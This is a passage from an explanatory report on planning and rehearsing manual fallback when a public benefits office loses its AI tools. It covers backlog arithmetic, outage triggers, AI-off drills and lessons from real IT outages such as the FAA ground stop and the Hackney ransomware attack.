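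When the AI comes back, the office can only keep up with new work, so the backlog remains until there is extra capacity. If overtime adds 10%, or 120 decisions a day, clearing the backlog takes 18 working days. Each day of outage therefore requires six working days of recovery, or twelve if the extra capacity is only 5%.

This calculation helps set the maximum tolerable outage. If managers decide the office must be back to normal within 21 working days of the AI failing, manual work can cover an outage of at most three days. For anything longer, they need a second supplier or borrowed staff.

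The backlog lasts 18 days, but how long each applicant waits depends on the order in which officers decide cases. If officers take urgent cases first and the rest in order of arrival, the longest wait for a non-urgent applicant is about two working days. If they decide each day's new applications first and use only the 120 spare decisions for the backlog, someone will wait the full 18 days after the AI returns.

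Now suppose that 15% of applications are urgent because the heating is already off. That makes 180 a day, well within the manual output of 480. Even if these cases were so complicated that each officer could decide only five a day, the office would get through 200.

Without the AI's ranking, officers have to find the urgent cases themselves. If a person can tell from the form in one minute whether a case is urgent, sifting 1,200 applications takes 20 hours a day, or about three officers working seven-hour days. The other 37 can decide 444 cases, enough to cover every urgent one. But if the only sign of urgency is deep in the attachments and each sift takes ten minutes, sifting takes 200 hours, or 29 officers. The remaining 11 can decide only 132 cases, and 48 urgent applicants go without a decision that day. The office could prevent this by adding a question to the form, long before any outage,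 asking whether the heating is off.

The manual rate of 12 a day is a guess until officers have tested it in an AI-off exercise. The number of applications may also rise. The National Audit Office warns that people's own AI tools can cause surges in online submissions, and at 1,500 applications a day, the backlog would grow by 1,020 a day.

### Who may start the fallback, and when

If an office has written down when to switch to manual work, staff don't have to argue about whether a failure is bad enough. AWS suggests conditions such as an error rate above 50% for 15 minutes or a complete loss of service for five minutes. An office can adapt these figures to its own limits. If eviction payments have a one-day limit, for example, the office might switch after an hour without summaries.

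Triggers of this kind do not catch silent failures, so the office also has to check the content of the summaries. Suppose an official compares 20 randomly chosen summaries a day with the full files. If the fault affects one summary in ten, the day's sample has an 88% chance of including at least one faulty summary. If it affects one in fifty, the chance drops to 33%, so the office also needs to count complaints and reports from officials. A sensible trigger might be two confirmed omissions of the same kind in one day.

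Fairly junior staff should have the authority to stop using the AI, because a false alarm usually does less harm than a delay. In the heating office, an unnecessary half-day stop adds 360 applications to the backlog, which takes three days to clear. Half a day of faulty summaries produces 600 decisions, some of which will have left people without heating. Officers may have to redo those 600 decisions by hand, which is more than the whole office can manage in a day.

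A duty manager could be allowed to switch to manual work for the rest of the day without approval, and the head of operations would then decide whether to continue manual work after that. Both need named deputies. CMS requires its training to cover the criteria for declaring a disaster and who may declare one. Caseworkers need the same information because they will often be the first to see the problem.

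The plan also needs a rule for when to resume using AI. After a provider outage, the office can restart once the service has been stable for a set time, perhaps an hour. After a silent failure, the office needs more than the supplier's assurance that the system is fixed. It should first test the repaired system on files whose important facts it already knows, including several with medical letters after page forty, and then recheck the decisions officials made during the fault.

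## Designing and running a fallback exercise

The benefits office's fallback plan assumes that officials can read whole files at a tolerable speed, that a supervisor can pick out the eviction cases and that the duty manager will order the fallback in time. Nobody knows whether these assumptions are true until staff have tried the plan. An exercise can test them, but only some kinds of exercise measure the work itself.

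### Tabletop, functional and full-scale exercises

The *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020), US guidance that sets out a common method for emergency exercises, sorts them into seven types by how much staff do. Seminars, workshops, tabletop exercises and games are discussions, while drills, functional exercises and full-scale exercises have staff respond in real time.

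*Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006), a handbook from the US standards agency NIST, allows two to eight hours for a tabletop exercise. A facilitator describes an emergency and asks the participants what they would do, while a second person takes notes. Managers and operational staff have different responsibilities, so they start in separate sessions and hold a joint one later. The handbook recommends a short scenario because participants tend to spend their time criticizing a detailed one.

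A tabletop exercise tests roles and contacts, but not whether staff can still do the calculations for irregular payslips by hand. A benefits office might learn from one that the duty manager's deputy left in March, or that two people each expect the other to ring the supplier.

In a functional exercise, staff carry out their duties in a simulated setting for a few hours to several days. Organisers send them scripted messages called injects. In one of Grance and colleagues' examples, the van carrying the backup tapes is stuck in traffic and will arrive three hours late. In HSEEP, however, a functional exercise mostly concerns management and usually only simulates the movement of people and equipment. An office could therefore follow HSEEP and have managers make decisions all day without any caseworker opening a file.

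A full-scale exercise is the largest type and often involves several organisations, which move real people and equipment. It could test whether the benefits office, the council and the courts can coordinate if they all lose the same supplier. An office that only wants to test how it handles payslips doesn't need an exercise this large.

A drill is a good way to test manual fallback. *Exercise Descriptions*, from the US emergency management agency FEMA, describes a drill as a supervised activity that checks one function in one organisation, and lists keeping up current skills among its uses. For example, ten officials could spend a morning calculating earnings from payslips, which would reveal more about manual fallback than a large exercise for managers.

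CMS, the US Medicare and Medicaid agency, matches the exercise to the importance of the IT system. A low-impact system needs only a tabletop exercise, a moderate-impact system needs a functional exercise, and a high-impact system needs a full-scale functional exercise. The exercises test whether systems will recover, and the CMS handbook says that contingency plans are "not exercised to test the technical competence of personnel". In a manual fallback, people do the work, so their competence is the main thing to test. An office can therefore use the CMS method but has to write its own objective.

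AWS recommends tabletop exercises every quarter and full drills twice a year, away from live systems. It claims that the drills catch everything that tabletop exercises miss. This is a supplier's advice rather than a research finding. "Everything" is also too strong, since a one-day drill can't show how tired people will be on the third day of an outage.

### The US tabletop exercises on AI

The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, has run two tabletop exercises on AI with companies, other federal bodies and international partners. In the first, on 13 June 2024, more than 50 AI experts worked through a simulated cyber incident involving an AI system, according to Akin Gump's *CISA, JCDC, Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise* (2024). It lasted four hours, according to SC Media's *Initial AI cyber tabletop exercise spearheaded by CISA*.

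Both exercises were mainly about sharing information. The objectives in CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* include finding opportunities to share information, examining how companies respond to a multistage AI incident and improving response plans. In the second exercise, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure tried out a draft playbook for working together on AI security incidents.

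Judging by those objectives, neither exercise tested manual service. The closest objective concerns organisations' resilience during and after a serious AI incident. Participants may well have discussed working without AI as part of this, but they would not have practised it.

Lucas, who apparently took part in the exercise, called it valuable in his blog post *Thoughts* and wanted more of them. He also thought "information sharing" was too broad a problem, and wanted to know what specific information each party lacked. "Testing resilience" is also too broad an aim for a benefits office. It would do better to test whether the officials on duty can find an eviction notice in a sixty-page file before eleven o'clock.

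### A proposal to prove 72 hours without AI

A more demanding idea from 2026 discussions of AI safety would require institutions to prove that they can run for 72 hours without AI while keeping errors within agreed limits. Institutions would measure how soon people regain safe manual control, how many errors they make and what share of staff have taken part in AI-off drills.

The proposal concerns chemical plants and uses a hypothetical scenario. AI software has helped to tune a distillation column for three years when it starts recommending settings that make the column unstable. The operators switch it off, expecting to steady the column within 15 to 30 minutes, but find that they could need much longer. One junior operator has never run the column without the software and has only seen it covered in training slides. The scenario illustrates what an exercise might uncover, but it is not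 evidence that any real plant has this problem.

The measurements would suit a benefits office better than the 72-hour figure would. A chemical plant has separate safety equipment that can bring it to a safe state within seconds without the AI, but a tenant whose eviction is due on Thursday has no equivalent protection. A single figure of 72 hours would also be too lax for eviction payments and needlessly strict for letters confirming a new address.

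A three-day exercise would test whether officials can keep up manual work from one day to the next, which a one-day exercise can't. Officials who cope on Monday may be making more mistakes by Wednesday, with a growing backlog and two colleagues off sick. An office that has rehearsed only a single day should allow for this when it estimates how long it could keep working manually.

### Preparing an AI-off day

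The benefits office should start with an objective it could fail to meet. HSEEP recommends that objectives be specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound, and gives the example of a city whose staff must send a public alert within 15 minutes of hearing about a chemical spill. The office's objective might be that, with the AI off from 9:00 to 17:00, two teams of four officials will take until 11:00 at the latest to find every application that involves an eviction, decide those applications the same day and get no more than one decision in ten wrong.

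The supervisor directing the exercise picks the eight officials by lot, four from those who did the job before the office had the AI and four from those who joined afterwards. The two groups work separately on identical queues so that the exercise shows what the newcomers can't do without the veterans' help. In a real outage they would sit together and the newcomers would ask the veterans, so a later exercise can mix the groups.

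To protect real applicants, the teams work on copies of 30 closed applications with the names changed. Four officials using AI normally process 30 applications in a day. The copies sit in a test version of the case system that can't send letters or make payments, and every page carries the word "exercise", as HSEEP advises for exercise documents.

With closed files, the office can also mark the decisions officials make in the exercise. The easiest files to use are those the office has already double-checked by having a second official decide the case again from the full file. If the rules have changed since, whoever prepares the files has to update the answers.

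Three other caseworkers help run the day. Two observe one team each, and the third plays everyone outside the room, including tenants, landlords and the AI supplier. That leaves 29 officials to work on live applications, using the AI and handling eviction cases first.

The IT staff then find and switch off every AI tool available to the eight participants. These include the summaries, scores and draft letters, the AI search in the rulebook, and the writing assistant in the word processor. The day before the exercise, someone should log in as a participant and check whether any AI tool still works.

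According to Grance and colleagues, planning for a functional exercise starts three to six months ahead. A single office should need less time, especially once it has a set of marked files to reuse.

### The timed events

The director works from a timetable that pairs each event with the response it ought to produce. Participants don't see it.

| Time | Event | Expected response | What the observers record |
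|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | A message reports that the AI has been down since 8:00 | The duty manager starts manual fallback | Minutes until she gives the order; who can find the written instructions |
| 9:15 | Each team gets its 30 files in random order | Officials find the three evictions, one of them on page 48 | When each of the three reaches the front of the queue |
| 10:30 | A "tenant" sends in six irregular payslips | An official works out the average wage by the written rule | Time taken, help sought, answer reached |
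| 13:30 | The most experienced member of each team is away for half an hour | The others carry on | Questions that nobody left can answer |
| 15:00 | The "supplier" reports that the AI is working again | The duty manager applies the plan's conditions for returning to AI | Whether anyone tries to use it early |
| 17:00 | The exercise ends | Officials hand in their notes | Applications decided, part-finished and unopened |

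An exercise can stall if somebody doesn't do what the timetable expects. Under HSEEP, organisers keep spare messages to get it moving again. If the duty manager has not acted by 9:30, someone playing the head of operations might ring to ask why no letters are going out. The observers record the missed response, and the rest of the day still produces some results.

Observers take notes and don't help. Each has a sheet listing what to look for, so that the two sets of notes can be compared. When CMS's note-takers disagree about a result, they discuss it and try to agree before anyone writes the report. CMS also counts it as a finding if a participant turns up without a copy of the plan. The benefits office could do the same with the offline instructions.

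The office also needs a stopping rule. Grance and colleagues have the director end an exercise at once if a real emergency occurs. In this exercise, the director should stop if the live AI fails, if the 29 officials on live work can't get through the day's evictions, or if an exercise document turns up in the live system. Anyone in the room should be able to stop the exercise with an agreed phrase, such as "real case", that nobody could mistake for part of the scenario.

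### Debrief, corrections and repeat test

The debrief starts at 17:00 and runs for half an hour, as overtime, so it doesn't shorten the working day being measured. Grance and colleagues suggest asking participants what they did well, where they need more training and which parts of the plan need to change. The newest official should probably speak first, before a supervisor has explained what went wrong.

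Suppose the four veterans decided 16 applications and the four newcomers decided ten. Four of the 26 decisions were wrong. The newcomers made three of those errors, all involving earnings.

FEMA's *HSEEP Information Sheet* (2020) includes root cause analysis among the methods for evaluating an exercise, and the observers' notes supply the material for it. In this case, the notes show that the newcomers converted weekly wages to monthly wages by multiplying by four. A month has about 4.33 weeks, so they understated applicants' incomes by nearly 8%. The old paper worksheet had the right figure, but the office threw the worksheet away when it brought in the AI, so it would be a poor conclusion that newcomers need more training.

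The correction can now be as specific as the objective. The training officer will restore the worksheet by 30 November, and all ten newcomers in the office will use it correctly on three test files by 15 December. CMS requires a written plan with milestones for any weakness that staff can't fix before the next exercise.

A repeat test then shows whether the correction worked. It can be short, perhaps a morning of payslips. It should use different files and, if possible, different newcomers, because the same people would do better on the same files even if the worksheet were useless.

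Measuring officials' performance can make it harder to get them to be honest. Under HSEEP, participants in a tabletop exercise should know that they are making decisions in a "no-fault environment". An AI-off day produces marks for individual officials, and people who expect a bad mark to reach their manager will find ways to avoid taking part. The office could give each official her own results in private and report only the totals for veterans and newcomers. Managers would then not know exactly who is weak at payslips, but that seems an acceptable trade-off for finding out that the weakness exists.

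### An exercise for silent failure

The examples in official guidance are mostly emergencies that staff can see, such as fires and power cuts. An AI summariser that drops everything after page forty fails without any visible sign, so the office needs a second exercise for failures like this.

In this exercise, the AI stays on. Eight officials spend a morning deciding closed applications on a test copy of the system, which provides summaries and scores as usual. The organisers have altered the copy so that, at some point in the morning, the summaries start leaving out everything after page forty. The reporting channel and duty manager are the same as on an ordinary day.

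Officials who know that there is a fault will hunt for it. The office can't honestly hide that the morning is an exercise, but it can run one every month and toss a coin each time to decide whether to include a fault. The mornings without a fault show how often officials raise false alarms. Officials will still be more alert than on a normal day, so the results are a best case. Planting errors in everyday work comes closer to normal conditions, but a single planted error tests one reviewer rather than whether the whole office can stop, which this exercise does test.

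The observers record when an official first opens a faulty summary, when somebody first notices an omission, when somebody first tells the duty manager, and when the summaries disappear from every screen. If these happen at 9:40, 10:10, 11:25 and 12:05, the whole response takes 145 minutes. At its normal speed of 300 decisions in a seven-hour day, the full office would make about 104 decisions in that time. If three files in ten have important evidence after page forty, about 31 of those decisions would rely on a summary that omits it.

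The longest gap in this example is the 75 minutes between noticing and reporting, which is plausible. Even if officials overlooked nine omissions out of ten, an office with 90 affected files a day would still notice about nine on the first day. But nine different people would probably notice them, and each might correct their own case and move on without reporting it. The Home Office's inbox received seven reports in four months, which suggests that this happens. A button on the screen for reporting a bad summary might then help more than further vigilance training.

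An exercise with only eight officials can also end without anyone noticing the fault. If the fault is present from the start, nine of the 30 or so files they handle in a morning would be affected. At the same rate of noticing, there is a 39% chance that they miss all nine. One morning in which nobody notices the fault is therefore weak evidence against those officials, but three in a row would be hard to attribute to chance.

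The exercise should also test who can stop the system. In one session, the director can declare the duty manager unreachable and see whether her deputy knows he may give the order to stop. Observers should then check that officials have stopped using the system, because some may keep reading summaries already open in another window.

After the stop, staff need to find out when the fault began. The organisers can put thirty days of older summaries in the test copy and have the fault start on one of those days. Staff compare ten summaries from the middle day with the original files, then repeat the check in the earlier half if they find an omission or the later half if they don't. Five rounds, or about 50 files, are enough to find the day. If the fault affects three files in ten, a batch of ten from a faulty day has a 97% chance of including at least one omission. The method only works if the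 office has kept the old summaries, and the exercise is an easy way to check whether it has.

### Returning to AI

CMS says an exercise should cover the smooth resumption of normal operations. That step can fail in its own ways, but it is tempting to leave out because everyone is eager to finish.

First, the duty manager has to apply the plan's conditions, which after a silent failure include the test on files with known facts. The 72-hour proposal sensibly adds a step in which the AI returns only as an adviser at first, while people keep running the plant and compare its advice with their own judgement. In the benefits office, officials could share out the first twenty applications and decide each one from the file before opening its summary. This would take most of them no more than part of a morning.

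Next, each manual decision has to go into the case system exactly once. An application that an official approved on paper may still look undecided on the screen, and a colleague could pay it a second time. Observers can test for this by counting the entries at the end.

Then somebody has to check the work done during the exercise. Refusals and eviction payments should come first, because mistakes there do the most harm, followed by a random sample of the rest. The AI can help choose which cases to check, but it shouldn't assess them. If a new summary conflicts with a manual decision, a second official reads the file.

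The exercise can show how well comparing manual decisions with the AI's finds errors, because the organisers know the right answers. Suppose the office made 26 decisions manually and got four wrong, and the AI disagrees with eight of the 26, including three of the wrong ones. Officials would then reread eight files to correct three errors, and would miss the fourth unless its file was also picked in a random sample for rereading.

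### What to measure

Each measure needs a fixed definition, or the office can't compare one exercise with the next.

| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first correct manual decision | From the loss of the AI to the first decision that later proves right | 9:00 to 10:20, or 80 minutes |
| Cases per officer | Decisions in a full day, divided by the officials taking part | 4 for veterans, 2.5 for newcomers |
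| Error rate | Share of decisions that differ from the agreed answer | 4 of 26, or 15% |
| Share of staff tested | Current officials who have worked with the AI off in the past year, divided by all who do the task | 8 of 40, or 20% |
| Time to stop a silent failure | From the first faulty summary opened to the removal of summaries from every screen | 145 minutes |

The first measure specifies a "correct" decision because a hurried official can produce a wrong one in ten minutes. The clock must start when the AI becomes unavailable, even if the duty manager takes an hour to order the switch to manual work, because applicants are waiting during that hour too.

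An exercise average can give a poor estimate of the office's capacity if the participants don't match its mix of staff. The eight participants decided an average of 3.25 applications each, which would give 130 a day for forty officials. But half the participants were newcomers, while the office has 30 veterans and ten newcomers. Weighted for this, the estimate is 145 a day, compared with the 300 applications that arrive.

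An error rate from the exercise is hard to interpret without a baseline. If 8% of decisions were wrong before the AI was introduced, a 10% error rate without it would not be alarming. Old records may provide the earlier rate, though the rules and the mix of applications have probably changed since. A better baseline is a set of files that two experienced officials have decided independently without AI, discussing any they disagreed on. Some officials should also decide comparable files with the AI, to show how many errors they would make even when it is available.

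The small number of decisions is a further limit. Four errors in 26 decisions are compatible with a true error rate of about 4% to 35%. One AI-off day can expose a faulty method, such as multiplying by four, but it can't show that the error rate has risen from 8% to 10%. To detect a change that small, the office would have to combine the results of many exercises.

### How an exercise can mislead

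Advance notice inflates the results, because an official with a month's warning can reread the rulebook. Grance and colleagues tell organisers to send written invitations as soon as possible, which makes sense because people have to be available. The office could announce the month but give the exact day only to the supervisors who arrange cover. Signs of cramming include a jump in rulebook downloads the week before, home-made crib sheets on desks, and a manual rate that drops the first time an exercise is run without warning.

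Choosing volunteers causes a similar problem, because people who offer to work without AI are likely to be good at it. This will show in the records: the same names will recur across reports, or the participants will have decided more cases than average on ordinary days.

Sometimes AI tools are still running during the exercise. For example, the scanning software might extract wages from payslips, or the search box might return answers in full sentences. Network logs can show requests to a language model from participants' computers. A simpler sign is that the work seems to take no longer without the AI, or that the "manual" letters read just like the AI's.

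Easy files can also make the results misleading. If the exercise files average 25 pages and the live ones average 45, the office hasn't measured how well staff would handle their actual work.

The most common way to waste a fallback exercise may be to run it well and then not act on the findings. This is also the easiest failure to spot, because the same finding appears in two consecutive reports, or a correction has no owner and no due date.

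### The cost in delayed cases

The AI-off day takes eight participants and three helpers away from live applications. At 7.5 decisions for each of these eleven caseworkers, about 83 applications are delayed. If the office can add 10% to its output through overtime, it will clear them in three working days. All 83 are ordinary applications with a limit of ten working days, so the delay is inconvenient but should not be dangerous.

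Switching off the AI for the whole office and all its live work would be more realistic but much more expensive. At 145 decisions a day, 155 applications would go undecided, which would take six days of overtime to clear. At the error rate in the exercise, about 22 of the 145 decisions would be wrong, and the mistakes would affect real people unless somebody checked every decision before it went out. An office should do well on closed files before it considers this, and then start with a few ordinary applications and have a second official check the decisions.

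Two AI-off days a year, plus a week's preparation by two people, would mean about 240 fewer decisions, roughly a third of 1% of the 75,000 or so the office makes each year. Each monthly silent-failure morning would reduce the total by about 30 more, not counting the organisers' time.

The return looks poor if the office counts only decisions. If the restored worksheet brought the newcomers up to the veterans' speed, the office could decide 160 applications a day by hand instead of 145. It would then need 16 days of outage a year to make up the 240 decisions, which is more than most offices would expect.

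The better argument is that delay harms some applicants more than others. An ordinary applicant who waits three more days is still within the time limit, but a tenant whose eviction notice stays unread on page 48 may lose her home. The exercise also showed that some newcomers couldn't convert a weekly wage to a monthly one. They are unlikely to catch a conversion error in an AI summary either, so the worksheet is useful even when nothing has failed.

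This reasoning supports AI-off days only for work with short time limits or serious consequences. A two-hour tabletop exercise is enough for letters confirming a new address.

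## What real outages show about working by hand

Most documented cases of public bodies working by hand began with a general IT failure, not the loss of an AI tool. The closest AI case is the Pentagon's removal of Claude, after which some staff went back to querying data in Excel. Accounts of the removal include no figures for how quickly or accurately those staff worked.

An AI outage would have much in common with an IT failure. Somebody has to notice the fault and order the switch to manual work, staff work more slowly, a backlog grows, and the manual work has to be entered into the system afterwards. But in an IT failure staff often lose access to records while using skills they practise every day, whereas in an AI outage they usually still have the records but may be out of practice at the task. IT failures also tend to be obvious, so they are poor evidence of whether officials would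 notice an AI that keeps running but gets things wrong.

### The ground stop of November 2026

On Friday 13 November 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, halted departures nationwide because its radar and radio links had become unreliable. The trouble started at a remote site in El Dorado, Arkansas, where a technician from the contractor L3Harris was installing a router, a device that directs network traffic. His first attempt, on 21 October, had failed. The FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, told Congress that a flaw in a fibre-optic line had kept the router from configuring properly and that the technician "forced it through", according to MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026). A flood of messages then spread from a backup copper line across the network, disrupting 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude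 flights.

According to WOKV's *Timeline of the FAA nationwide ground stop*, the order lasted four hours and 21 minutes, from 3:54 p.m. to 8:15 p.m. Eastern time. Other reports range from four hours to nearly five, partly because some count from about 3:30 p.m.

Roughly 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the order came, and controllers had to land them with whatever still worked. In KCLU's *Air traffic controllers' union head on the nationwide ground stop* (2026), Nick Daniels, president of the controllers' union, explained that a controller whose frequency keeps cutting out finds a nearby colleague whose frequency can reach the aircraft and moves the pilot to it. Chokshi's *Pilots and controllers kept communicating during ground stop of US flights* lists further backups: emergency frequencies, text messages, satellite links and coloured lights from the control tower, which pilots can acknowledge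 by rocking their wings. Controllers probably didn't need most of these, because some radio and radar kept working throughout.

The fallback also worked because the FAA reduced controllers' workload. It let only critical military, police and emergency flights take off, so controllers had fewer aircraft to handle as planes landed. But airlines cancelled more than 18,000 flights over three days, disrupting over 1.5 million people, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue*. A benefits office could also reduce its workload by closing its application form for a day, but people who need an allowance would still need it the next morning.

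The FAA also acted quickly. WOKV reported that the instability began at 3:36 p.m., 18 minutes before the order. Daniels told KCLU that controllers are the first to notice a fault and that reporting it is part of their job. Home Office officials, by contrast, seldom reported bad summaries. A radio that cuts out is much easier to notice than a missing medical letter, but the comparison still suggests that an office should make reporting faults part of the job.

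### How the backups performed

The fault also disrupted the FAA's backup lines, though they did not fail completely. Controllers described intermittent signals on both their primary and backup lines, according to MPR News. The flood of messages had started on a backup line.

In an earlier, simpler failure in September 2026, a circuit failed at a regional air traffic facility whose only backup was a fibre line. Demirjian reports in *Ground stop highlights chronic vulnerabilities in US air traffic system* that operators then discovered a construction crew in New Jersey had severed 600 feet of the line. Airlines cancelled more than 430 flights before technicians fixed the problem several hours later. Switching to the backup line for even a minute after the crew's work would have revealed the break.

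A test like that would not necessarily have prevented the November failure. According to KSL's *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed*, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told senators that his department had expected work at the Arkansas site to have "limited to no impact" on national airspace, so the contractor was doing it on a busy Friday afternoon. People who believe a site is unimportant won't write an exercise in which it brings down the network. The benefits office could make the same mistake with its scanner, which looks like office equipment but supplies every page the AI reads. Switching off one component at a time in a test system can reveal dependencies that nobody suspected.

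Recovery depended on technicians rather than manual work. They blocked traffic from El Dorado and a second suspect site in Amarillo, Texas, and disabled a broadcasting function on about 60 similar routers, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*. Controllers kept aircraft safe in the meantime. The published accounts credit the controllers' skill and teamwork but describe no earlier exercise in which a centre lost its primary and backup lines together. Controllers may have coped because they were familiar with faulty frequencies, which would support regular practice more than exercises.

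### Disputed causes

The FAA, its parent department and the contractor agree that a flood of messages overwhelmed the network, but disagree about why. Bedford blamed a bad installation on a faulty line. Duffy told senators that L3Harris had misconfigured a sound router, according to MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop*. L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent change from copper to fibre.

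These accounts could all be partly right, but they differ in whom they hold responsible, and each came from an organisation with an interest in the answer. Duffy said L3Harris had not handed over its network logs, while the company said FAA officials had been reading them at its headquarters since the day after the outage. Duffy has asked his department's inspector general to investigate L3Harris's management of the network and the FAA's oversight of the company, so the results may not reveal much about how well controllers managed with degraded equipment.

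The ground stop was one of a series of outages. Microsoft's email had failed the day before, JPMorgan Chase and United Airlines had outages on the Monday after, and Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA) had them on Tuesday. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed them to organisations updating old systems at the same time. Senator Josh Hawley was not persuaded, saying that if it was a coincidence, it was "the greatest coincidence in the history of the world", as quoted in Khaleej Times' *Tech outage wave reaches US government; Trump says all is 'fine'* (2026).

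Some security experts shared his doubts. In the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’*, Marcus Rogers of Purdue University asked how organisations that did not know the cause could rule out a cyberattack. Herbert Lin of Stanford thought it very unlikely that a common agent was behind the failures, but could not rule it out. T.J. Marlin, who runs a technology company, thought the failures were unlikely to be pure coincidence and suspected a shared vendor, update or dependency, possibly AI.

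Rob Karas, an official at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, had his team compare that week's network outages with those of the previous 52 weeks. On 18 November, he said they were "up a little bit" but not significantly (MeriTalk, 2026). This weakens the idea of a general breakdown, but it doesn't settle whether the big failures had a common cause, because a count of outages gives a grounded air fleet the same weight as a small website. However, journalists and officials were watching closely after the first two failures, so later ones got attention they might not have received in an ordinary month.

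Clayton's explanation fits the NSA failure better than the FAA one. The NSA was installing security patches, but the FAA's contractor was replacing a router as part of a long upgrade. Duffy said the FAA's new AI tool, SMART, had played no role. AI seems to have contributed indirectly to the NSA failure, since Clayton said somebody had used AI to discover the vulnerability the agency was patching. Senator Mark Warner argued that AI finds weaknesses so fast that organisations have to patch many systems at once. If he is right, an office should expect its main system and its backup to need urgent patches in the same week, and should avoid installing both on the same day.

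### Three days at the National Security Agency

NSANet, the network NSA staff use to exchange classified information, was disrupted for three days. The cause was a set of patches to PHP, a common programming language, after which some systems did not restart as expected. Matishak (2026), in *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions*, reported that the agency was mostly back to normal by Friday 20 November. Some sites still opened late for non-essential staff that day, and some of those staff had to check in with their supervisors.

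The NSA said its "mission-critical capabilities" had stayed fully operational and its infrastructure had "multiple layers of redundancy", according to Republic World's *NSA Internal Network Goes Offline Amid Week Of US System Outages*. Two unnamed sources told Matishak that the disruption had not harmed intelligence work at the agency's Georgia site, which focuses on the Middle East, or its support for the president's trip to Asia.

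Outsiders cannot check any of this. The agency has not described what its staff did without the network, how much work they postponed or whether they had rehearsed. It would also be reluctant to tell foreign governments that it had been unable to do its job. The case shows at most that an organisation can lose its internal communications for days without an obvious public failure, perhaps because it runs its most important systems separately.

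### Hungary's return to paper prescriptions

In August 2025 a technical fault took down several of Hungary's online government services. Most came back quickly, but EESZT, the national electronic health system that stores patients' documents and handles electronic prescriptions, stayed down longer. Alfahír, a Hungarian news site, reported during the outage that the ministries said it was EESZT's longest caused by a technical fault since the system started in 2017.

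Pharmacists could no longer look up what a doctor had prescribed, so the government let them rely on paper. What a patient paid depended on which document she could show:

- With an ordinary paper prescription, she got her medicine at the usual subsidised price.
- With a certificate confirming the electronic prescription, she also got the subsidy.
- With any other medical document that gave the medicine's name, strength and dosage, she could have the medicine but had to pay the full price.

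This fallback was sensible because it relied on copies of the failed system's information that patients already held, and it allowed treatment on weaker evidence. But a patient who could not afford the full price might still have gone without. The benefits office could similarly accept a tenant's own copy of her eviction notice when the case system is down.

Hungary could do this quickly because paper prescriptions were still valid. Even so, the interior ministry had to order on-call doctors' surgeries to provide paper prescriptions during the outage, which suggests some surgeries were not ready. The reported measures include no figure for delayed treatment and no earlier rehearsal.

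The opposition party Jobbik concluded more broadly that the state should keep in-person services running alongside digital ones. This would make the fallback much more reliable, since staff would use it every day. It would also add a permanent cost, so the argument is strongest for services that people cannot safely wait for, such as medicine.

### More than a year in Hackney

In October 2020, criminals attacked Hackney Council in London with ransomware, software that encrypts an organisation's files so that the attackers can demand payment to unlock them. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, reprimanded the council in July 2024. It found that the attackers had encrypted 440,000 files and affected at least 280,000 people, and that some services had not returned to normal until 2022. Housing benefit work fell behind, and the council could not carry out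 property searches for months, which delayed house sales.

The regulator criticised Hackney Council for failing to apply security patches to all its devices and for leaving an insecure password on a dormant account. Although the NSA's outage came from installing a patch, an agency can't avoid outages just by updating its systems more slowly, because Hackney suffered from a missing one.

The reprimand concerns data security, so it officially reviews why the attackers got in, not how well staff worked by hand or whether they had practised. The length of the disruption is still informative. If the invented benefits office had to work manually for a year, making 145 decisions a day, its backlog would reach 38,750. Clearing that with 10% overtime would take just over five years. This office can rely on manual fallback for days or perhaps weeks. For a longer outage, it needs replacement software,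 borrowed staff or simpler rules, such as continuing each tenant's last payment until somebody can review it.

### Hospitals that lose their records

Hospitals have more experience with this problem than most government offices because they plan for "downtime", the hours when electronic patient records are unavailable. In *Implications of electronic health record downtime*, Larsen, Fong and colleagues (2018) searched 80,381 reports of patient safety events and found 76 that explicitly involved downtime. Of these, 37 involved laboratory orders and results, and another 11 involved medication.

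Staff had not followed downtime procedures, or had none to follow, in 35 of the reports, and had carried them out successfully in 21. The study can't show that procedures prevent harm, because staff filed these reports when something had gone wrong, so the sample leaves out every outage that ended well. A hospital where staff follow the procedures might have hundreds of uneventful, unreported outages.

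The 21 reports are also useful because they describe cases where something went wrong even though staff followed the plan. A procedure can work as written and still be too slow for an urgent blood test. The benefits office should therefore measure whether the eviction payment went out in time, as well as whether officials followed the instructions.

### Why working by hand fails

Losing access to records does the most damage, because skill can't replace them. Hungarian pharmacists could keep working because patients brought the information with them, but in Hackney, attackers had encrypted the files. The offline list of urgent cases would help, but it puts sensitive details outside the main system, so the office should encrypt each copy and delete the old copy when a new one replaces it.

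AWS warns against storing emergency instructions on the system whose failure they cover. These cases don't document that mistake, but the FAA's backup lines had a similar weakness, because the fault that disrupted the main service could also affect them. An office can check whether its manual instructions would be available in an outage by asking a new employee to find them with her computer switched off.

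An otherwise sound manual fallback can fail if there are too few staff. Liz Fong-Jones, who has worked on software resilience for 20 years, told reporters that part of a system's resilience comes from people who are experienced with it. Several of the organisations that had outages in November 2026 had cut jobs, although Khaleej Times reported no evidence that the cuts had caused the failures. AI makes this problem worse if an agency uses the time it saves to employ fewer people. If AI let the benefits office cut its officials from 40 to 30, the number of applications they could process by hand would fall from 145 a day to about 109, while 300 kept arriving. A business case for AI that counts the saved salaries should also count the lost manual capacity.

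Entering paper decisions into the computer system after an outage takes longer than people expect. After three days of manual work, the benefits office would have 435 decisions on paper. At six minutes each, one official would need 43.5 hours, or about six working days, to enter them. In that time, she could have decided 47 more applications with AI. Until she finishes, the records are incomplete. A Hungarian doctor might similarly have opened a patient's electronic record after the outage and not seen a medicine that a pharmacist had dispensed on paper.

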